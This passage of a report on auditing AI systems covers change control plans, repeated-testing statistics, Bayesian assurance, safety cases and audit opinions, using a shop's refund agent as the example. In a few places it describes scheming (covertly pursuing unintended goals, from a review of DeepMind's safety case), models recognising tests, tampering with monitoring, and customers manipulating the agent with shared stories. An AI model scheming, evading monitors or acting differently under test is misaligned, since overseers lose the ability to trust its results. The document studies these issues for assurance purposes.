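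In the first figures available, from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan. More than half of the 28 were for radiology. The share may have risen since, as the FDA did not publish its final guidance until that December. The figures do not show how many manufacturers have used their plans, or whether the changes they made were safe.

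### One plan in use

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version together with a change control plan. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If lung capacity is missing, the software uses the first version.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and new versions of the system on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required the new version to meet the original's targets of detecting more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clearing more than 80% of those without it. The new version also had to be "non-inferior", meaning that the test had to rule out its being worse than the original by more than ten percentage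 points, a margin set in advance.

The new version detected 44.6% of patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for the old one, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, compared with 86.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the change in detection ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The new version passed because even a 1.2-point loss was well within the ten-point margin. The versions disagreed on only about ten of the 300 patients, so the study provides stronger evidence that the update did no great harm than that it helped.

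Testing both versions on the same patients keeps differences between patients from affecting the comparison. But the hospitals collected the cases between 2005 and 2018, so the test could not show how either version performs on today's patients. The company, which employed some of the researchers, also knew beforehand how the first version had performed on this group. The training data excluded these patients, but if the company keeps choosing between new versions by their results on the same 300 people, it will eventually favour one that happens to do well on them.

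A ten-point margin would allow detection to fall from 41% to 31%, and the software would miss about eight more of the 83 patients. If the company compared each version only with the one before it, several acceptable losses could add up to a large one. This plan limits the total decline by comparing every version with the original and keeping the fixed minimum of 30%.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

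The EU AI Act also separates planned changes from unplanned ones. When its rules for high-risk systems take effect, a provider will need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a change does not require a new assessment if the provider defined it during the original one and described it in the technical documentation.

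For example, the provider of a hiring tool might plan to retrain it every three months on new applications for the same kinds of job and specify the accuracy that each version must reach. Retraining within those limits would not require a new assessment. If the provider started selling the tool to rank employees for redundancy, a new assessment would be needed because the intended purpose would have changed.

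The Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A provider might write "periodic retraining to improve performance", which could cover almost anything, or might name the data, the tests and the limits. In 2023 the American, Canadian and British medical regulators published stricter principles, under which planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable. The Act's concept of a substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device rules, which creates a further difficulty for medical AI.

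The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan for changes before authorising it. Under the EU Act, the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own system, so it also writes the plan and judges whether a later change falls within it. Providers have a reason to describe their changes as planned or minor. An outside auditor can test that judgement by comparing the old and new versions on the same job applications.

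### A short plan for the refund agent

The refund agent doesn't need the FDA's approval and probably doesn't need an assessment under the EU Act, but the shop can use the same approach. The shop should write the plan, because an auditor who wrote it would later have to judge their own work. The auditor should review the plan before the first release.

| Change | Does the plan allow it? | Test before release | Main risk |
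|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the instructions | Yes, if the returns policy, tools and payment limits stay the same | Old and new versions answer the same 400 borderline requests | An edit aimed at one kind of request changes decisions on others |
| New tool | Yes, if it only reads records the agent can already see; otherwise the shop needs a new audit | A check of the access code, the 400 requests and two weeks of silent running | The agent gains another way to make payments or reveal data |
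| New base model | No, the shop needs a new audit | The full pass rule, stress tests and silent running | Any behaviour may change |

The 400 requests should all fall just outside what the policy allows, because a change in the agent is most likely to show there. The tester counts the requests that only the new version pays and those that only the old version pays. If the edit has made no difference, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. With 12 disagreements, there would then be about a 2% chance that the new version is the one that pays in ten or more. The plan could stop the release if chance would produce a split at least as lopsided towards the new version less than 5% of the time. Under that rule, ten of 12 would stop the release but seven of 12 would not.

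This comparison can detect when the agent has become much worse, but 400 requests are far too few to show that it meets the 0.1% limit. Small changes can also add up. The shop should therefore compare each edited version with both the previous version and the one the auditor tested, and repeat the full test every three months.

Connecting a new tool may take only one line of code, but it can be more dangerous than adding a sentence to the instructions. A parcel-tracking tool gives the agent better information about delivery dates, while a tool that issues gift vouchers gives it a new way to hand out money. The code that blocks late refunds would not block vouchers unless someone extended it. The plan therefore sorts tools by what they allow the agent to do.

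The shop may not always choose when the base model changes. If the provider announces a shutdown date, the shop should schedule the new audit to finish before then. If the provider changes the model without notice, the shop may detect the change by repeating some borderline requests every week. It should treat any change found this way as a new model, and employees could approve the agent's refunds until the auditor has tested it.

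Some changes cannot wait for tests. Myklebust and colleagues argue that teams need to solve security problems quickly, and report that Tesla took less than two weeks to fix the weaknesses that had let researchers remotely operate a car's brakes. If customers start sharing a story that persuades the agent to pay, a month of testing could cost the shop more than a hasty repair. The plan can allow emergency changes that only reduce what the agent may do, such as sending every request that resembles the story to an employee. The shop would then test a permanent fix in the usual way.

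### Twelve releases and twelve tests

Even with a good plan, testing every release creates a statistical problem. An agent with an error rate exactly at the 0.1% limit has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test of 2,995 requests, but that figure applies to a single test. Suppose the shop tests twelve monthly releases, with fresh requests each time, and the agent's true error rate never changes.

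| True error rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing all twelve | Chance of passing at least one of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 0.05% | 22% | Almost 0 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | Almost 0 | 46% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | Almost 0 | 3% |

An agent with a tenth of the permitted error rate has only about a 3% chance of passing all twelve tests (0.74¹²). On average, about three of its releases will fail even though they meet the shop's own standard. The developers may spend weeks looking for a fault, or stop taking failures seriously.

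Repeated testing makes a weak agent more likely to pass by chance. Suppose a shop tests an agent at the limit every month, changing a few words in its instructions after each failure. Each test has a 5% chance of passing the agent, so the chance that some version passes within a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. An agent slightly above the limit has almost the same chance. The version that passes would be no better than the others, but its test report would look the same as that of a good agent that passed the first time.

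### Remedies for repeated testing

The easiest remedy for false fails is to keep the approved version in service until a new one passes. If a good release fails by chance, the shop's update is delayed, but customers continue to use a version that has passed. This works only while the provider keeps the old model available, and it does not prevent false passes.

A larger test that allows a few errors also reduces false fails. With 6,300 requests and two errors allowed, the agent with an error rate of 0.01% has about a 73% chance of passing all twelve tests, up from 3%. But an agent with an error rate at the limit still has a 5% chance of passing each test, and so a 46% chance of passing at least one over the year.

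To limit false passes, the auditor can divide the 5% risk among the planned tests. With twelve tests, each gets about 0.42%, and a test that allows no errors then needs 5,478 requests (ln 0.00417 ÷ ln 0.999), but the good agent would fail 42% of such tests. If each test instead allows up to three errors in about 11,200 requests, an agent at the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing even one of the twelve, and the good agent has about a 72% chance of passing them all.

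That comes to about 134,000 conversations a year. At 10 cents each, they would cost more than $13,000, not counting the cost of judging the answers, while an agent at the limit makes only about five wrong refunds a year, worth $500. That cost might be reasonable for a bank testing an agent that transfers money, but the shop would do better to run fewer full tests. If it ran one every three months and allowed up to two errors in 6,300 requests in each, the good agent would have about a 90% chance of passing all four, and an agent at the limit would have about a 19% chance of passing at least one. The shop could check edits made between full tests with the shorter comparison on 400 requests.

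If nobody knows how many attempts the shop will need, the auditor can make each one harder than the last. The first attempt gets half of the 5%, the second gets half of what remains, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first zero-failure test then needs 3,688 requests, the second 4,380 and the third 5,073. Each later test needs about 693 more requests than the one before, which gives the shop a reason to find the cause of a failure before trying again.

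All these calculations require fresh requests for each test. Twelve tests of 2,995 would use almost 36,000, and the shop receives only 5,000 excluded requests a year. The auditor can reuse a test set more safely by hiding it from the developers and telling them only whether each version passed. The developers' choice of each version can then depend only on the earlier verdicts, so at most 4,095 different sequences of verdicts can lead to a version that the auditor tests. The set is safe to use twelve times if an agent at the limit has a chance of passing no greater than 5% divided by 4,095. This takes 11,308 requests with no errors, compared with almost 66,000 fresh ones for twelve separate tests with the same protection.

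The hidden set has drawbacks too. An agent with an error rate of 0.01% would fail a zero-failure test of that size about two-thirds of the time, so the auditor would need a larger set that allows some errors. The requests will also become less typical as customers' behaviour changes. The test conversations must also be kept out of the shop's logs, because the developers could read them there.

None of these methods works if the shop can run tests without the auditor's knowledge. The change control plan should require the shop to register each full test before it starts, with the version, the number of requests and the number of errors allowed, and to keep the result whether the agent passes or fails. A pass after eleven failures is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt, and the auditor can tell them apart only if the failures are on record.

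## Combining test results and process evidence into an audit opinion

At the end of an audit, the auditor has test results for one version of the refund agent and evidence about how the shop builds, changes and monitors it. Bayes' rule can combine the two into a single probability that the agent meets its limit. But the auditor first has to decide how much weight to give the process evidence, and has very little data to base that decision on.

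### What a good process is worth in tests

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each possible error rate before testing. It multiplies each probability by the chance that an agent with that error rate would have produced the test results, then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

An auditor who ignores the process evidence might use a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* tests without an error, the posterior probability that the rate is at most 0.1% is 1 − 0.999ⁿ⁺¹, which reaches 95% at 2,994 tests, one fewer than the pass rule requires. Unlike the pass rule's 95%, this 95% is the probability that the agent complies, and it depends on the prior.

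The uniform prior has the same effect as one clean test. If the process evidence justifies a prior equivalent to 1,000 clean tests, the auditor needs only 1,995 actual clean tests. If that evidence is worthless, the auditor has counted 1,000 tests that were never run, and an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 14% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A credit of 1,000 tests amounts to a 63% probability, before any testing, that the agent already meets the limit. Under the uniform prior, that probability is 0.1%. The uniform prior is probably too pessimistic, since it also implies a 50% chance that the agent pays more than half of all excluded requests, but this doesn't justify the 63% figure.

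Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that such a figure be based on the record of similar systems. The auditor would ask what share of systems built and checked in the same way turned out to be as good as their developers hoped. Refund agents have no such record, and building one would take about 3,000 clean tests for each earlier agent, or a long period of live use with reliable reviews.

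Process evidence also has to distinguish good agents from bad ones. Suppose 80% of agents that meet the limit come from developers with a written test plan, but so do 60% of agents that don't. Finding a plan multiplies the odds of compliance by 80 ÷ 60 = 1.33, which raises a 50% probability to 57%. A run of 2,995 tests with no errors is about 15 times as likely from an agent with an error rate of 0.01% as from one at the limit. The auditor must also avoid counting evidence twice. If a developer's process looks good mainly because its own tests found no errors, the auditor cannot use those tests both to support the prior and as test results.

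### Assuming the least favourable prior

Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others have developed a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The auditor states only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% sure the agent's error rate is at most 0.01%. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim.

If the tests find no errors, the least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at 0.01% and the other 10% just above the limit of 0.1%. These are the worst of the good agents and the best of the bad ones, so a clean test does as little as possible to tell them apart. The posterior confidence after *n* clean tests is then:

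0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% at 830 tests. The table gives the results for other starting points.

| Prior confidence that the error rate is at most 0.01% | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in the 0.1% limit | Confidence after 830 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 95% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 68% |
| 10% | 5,710 | 19% |

The method therefore requires fewer tests than the ordinary rule only if the auditor is more than about 56% sure that the agent is ten times better than it needs to be. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The RAND calculation requires 275 million miles without a death, while their method requires 69 million if the assessor is 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than people, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure.

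The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the auditor leaves unstated, but it uses the auditor's 90% figure without checking it. An auditor who should have said 50% will stop after 830 tests and report 95% confidence when the correct figure is 68%.

A single error can also eliminate the reduction in tests. Suppose the auditor is 90% sure of the 0.01% rate and can also defend a claim that no such agent has a rate below 0.001%. With one wrong refund, the method requires about 5,400 tests, compared with 4,740 under the ordinary rule. Under the least favourable prior in this case, a good agent would almost never make an error, so one error is strong evidence of a bad agent.

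Tests of an earlier version can also count if the auditor has grounds to think the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version passed 830 tests from the same 90% starting point. If the auditor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as good, the new version needs to pass about 240 more tests without a failure. If the auditor is only 80% sure, it needs to pass about 2,200, far more than the old version did, because the 20% doubt about the update outweighs the old results.

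### When caution goes wrong

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that conservative methods can still produce overconfident conclusions. They studied a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. After one failure, an assessor who did not record its type might conclude that some number of further successes would restore 95% confidence. An assessor who took the type into account could need about 1,000 times as many, and with weaker prior knowledge, no number would be enough.

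If the assessor doubts that the tests are independent, worst-case confidence in the system rises with the first failure-free tests but eventually falls towards zero as more accumulate. A long run of successes might come from a good system, or from a bad one that does well only while conditions stay easy, as can happen when thousands of refund requests come from the same few templates. The worst-case results give the minimum an assessor can conclude, not the most likely state of the system.

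Process evidence is therefore more useful for checking the assumptions behind a test result than for reducing the number of tests. Release records can show that the tested version is the one in use, and a register of tests can show that the shop did not hide eleven failed attempts. The auditor can check these facts without knowing how strongly good management predicts a low error rate.

### Safety cases

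Such assumptions belong in a safety case, an assurance case arguing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and others later adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A safety case's main claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might fail. A short case for the refund agent could rest on four claims.

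| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code blocks late refunds with no fault report | Code review and 100 deliberate crashes of the payment check | The agent can also issue vouchers, which the code does not check |
| The agent pays at most 0.1% of excluded requests like those in the test | 2,995 clean tests | The reviewers miss half of the wrong refunds |
| The test requests resemble live ones | A random sample of last year's requests and two weeks of silent running | Customers start sharing a new story online |
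| Customers meet the version that the auditor tested | Release records and weekly repeats of borderline requests | The provider changes the model between checks |

If each of the four claims independently had a 95% chance of being true, there would be only an 81% chance that all were true. The auditor can calculate this probability for the second claim but would have to guess it for the others. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) acknowledges "very significant difficulties" in obtaining credible numbers for whole cases. It recommends having people from outside the company search for defeaters.

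Critics often say that safety cases become "paper safety", documents written to justify a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for advanced AI risk this because they concentrate on the moment of release. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, and tests are one part of the argument for their safety. An AI developer, by contrast, may argue only that its tests found nothing wrong. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of making safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

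Another criticism is that a tidy argument can hide a weak step. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of inferring that an updated language model is safe because earlier versions caused no trouble and the new one does at least as well on safety benchmarks. The shop could easily make this argument about its agent, but the reasoning fails if the new version has a weakness that the benchmarks don't measure. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that assurance cases had served traditional systems well but were "floundering" with machine learning. They proposed stricter rules for building arguments and an active search for defeaters.

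### An outside review of a safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) applies those rules to a real safety case. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

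Two accidents are possible counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. These accidents show that ordinary controls can miss a disastrous change, though a deliberate saboteur might still find it harder to get one through than an honest employee.

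The reviewers also asked how much more likely each test result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison Bayes' rule requires. They did not publish numbers because their estimates were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment. They also argued that tests could not justify releasing such a system without evidence about the company's processes, which the published case did not provide.

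Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias toward finding it safe. One of them had helped create the method they used, so some of the faults they list may reflect a difference in approach. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or had written it as research. Even so, the review shows that outsiders can find important gaps without access to the model. The review took about four person-months, and leading companies often release their next major model in less time.

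### Borrowing the accountant's opinion

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, neither of which corresponds to a fixed percentage of confidence. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to reach a positive conclusion, such as that the accounts give a fair picture of the business. For limited assurance, they do less work, mostly asking questions and looking for unusual figures, and conclude only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong.

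A limited conclusion is easy to misread. If the refund auditor runs 200 conversations without an error, the auditor can truthfully report "we found no wrong refunds," but an agent that wrongly pays 1% of excluded requests, ten times the limit, has a 13% chance of producing the same result.

Accountants also have standard ways to report problems, and the refund auditor can adapt them.

| Opinion | When an accountant gives it | Example for the refund agent |
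|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are right in every important respect | No errors in 2,995 tests, and the agent meets the other parts of the rule |
| Qualified | The accounts are reliable except for one important matter | The agent passes, but the Spanish test sample is not representative |
| Adverse | Serious errors affect the accounts as a whole | The agent makes seven or more wrong refunds in 2,995 tests |
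| Disclaimer | The accountant could not get enough evidence to form an opinion | The shop will not show the auditor its payment records |

A single wrong refund fails the shop's zero-failure test, but it takes at least seven to show with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is above the 0.1% limit. An agent exactly at the limit would make three wrong refunds on average, and six or more about 8% of the time. If the agent makes between one and six, the auditor should report that the shop has not demonstrated compliance, without claiming that the agent breaks the limit.

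### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

A 95% confidence level accounts for luck in the sample, but not for the possibility that the company misled the auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that develop the most advanced models. The levels describe how much an auditor has taken on trust.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Forecast in January 2026 |
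|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its interface, the option to switch off some safeguards, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Feasible already, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | Feasible by early to mid-2026, with investment |
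| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

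Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. When those levels become available also depends on investment in research, and no auditor could meet a legal requirement for AAL-4 today.

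In the refund agent's audit, the auditor may read the shop's decision records and interview its staff, as at AAL-2, but have less access to the rented model than AAL-1 requires. A single assurance level would hide this difference, so the opinion should describe access to the shop and to the model separately.

An audit can also reach a conclusion that is correct for the part examined but doesn't hold for the whole organisation, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor might approve the agent on the shop's website without learning that a telephone version uses the same payment service with looser checks.

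Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. Auditors would list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and specify which changes require a new review. Aviation and information security already use versions of this rule. It is harder to apply to AI, partly because experts have not agreed on how large a change in behaviour should require a new review.

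### Trying out a third-party framework

Assessors using the framework of Kim and colleagues give a system one of four overall grades, which borrow their language from financial auditing. The lowest means the assessor did not have enough access. The others mean the system falls short of basic industry expectations, meets them without evidence of best practice, or follows best practice. Assessors decide the grade by scoring the process and the outcome at each stage of the system's life, from the original idea to monitoring.

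In the two pilots, the researchers interviewed four people who had worked on the document-tagging tool and seven involved with the housing tool. They learned that the company had built the tagging tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI. It had not consulted the intended users enough, and one employee described "building something that no one was asking for". The tool did badly in testing and never entered service. In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model would affect people but had no way to find out. Model tests alone would probably not have revealed either problem.

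The trial provides much less evidence about combining process and outcomes. The researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documents they would have needed to score outcomes, so they mainly tested the process half of the framework. They also used the first pilot to improve the method, and one of the two systems had already shut down. The six outside experts generally found the framework clear, but some warned that different assessors might reach different judgements. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such an assessment.

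The framework also gives every category equal weight. For the refund agent, a gap in the documentation could count as much as a high rate of wrong refunds. An overall grade can help the shop decide what to improve, but a reader who needs the error rate should look at the test result.

### How independence affects the evidence

A clean opinion is strong evidence only if the auditor would have reported a failure. With the zero-failure test, an honest auditor passes 74% of agents with an error rate of 0.01% and 5% of agents at the limit, so a pass is 15 times as likely for the better agent. If an auditor who wants to keep the client excuses half of the agents that fail, the pass rates rise to 87% and 52%, and a pass is only 1.7 times as likely for the better agent.

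Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but that this is not enough because the auditor may still hope for future work. They recommend that auditors avoid relying on one client for much of their income and disclose their financial ties. Auditors should also choose their own methods. Independence matters most where the evidence leaves room for judgement. An auditor who raises the prior confidence from 50% to 90% cuts the conservative Bayesian test from 3,270 requests to 830, and nobody can easily prove that 90% was wrong. The auditor should therefore record the prior and the reasons for it before testing starts.

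### A sample opinion for the refund agent

Suppose version 5 of the agent passes its first full test, and that the shop has also set a limit of 2% on wrongly refused claims. The auditor might write:

> We audited version 5 of the shop's website refund agent, with the model, instructions, tools and payment checks in the release record of 6 May, and compared its decisions with the returns policy of 1 May. In our opinion, except for requests in Spanish, the agent pays no more than 0.1% of the requests that the policy excludes. It paid none of 2,995 such requests, drawn at random from the past year's. An agent with an error rate above 0.1% would have had at most a 5% chance of this result. This was the only full test of version 5, and the shop's development process did not lead us to run fewer tests. The agent also approved all 149 valid claims in a separate random sample, which supports, with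 the same confidence, the shop's 2% limit on wrong refusals. It paid none of 299 excluded requests in Spanish, but we wrote 199 of these ourselves because the shop had received only 100, so we cannot say that the sample represents Spanish-speaking customers. We read the code that blocks late refunds, examined the release records and interviewed four employees. We could not inspect the model, and we relied on its provider's statement about which version was running. We do not know whether the model recognised our tests. We did not test photographs, messages that mix languages or customers who tell each other which stories win refunds, and we give no opinion on whether the agent could reveal personal data. This opinion expires on 31 August, or earlier if the model or returns policy changes, if the agent gains a tool that can make payments or open new records, or if live monitoring raises an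 alarm. The shop may edit the instructions under its change control plan, but the 0.1% figure applies only to version 5.

The opinion is qualified because one important part of the evidence is weak. The auditor uses the process evidence to establish which version the test covered and how many attempts the shop made, without turning it into a number. A manager can see what would justify more confidence, such as a larger sample of real Spanish requests or access to the model's internals.

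The auditor could also give each finding its own expiry date. Following the ratings by Gomez and colleagues, the refund result might expire after three months and the finding about the shop's approval procedure after a year, or sooner if someone changes the procedure.
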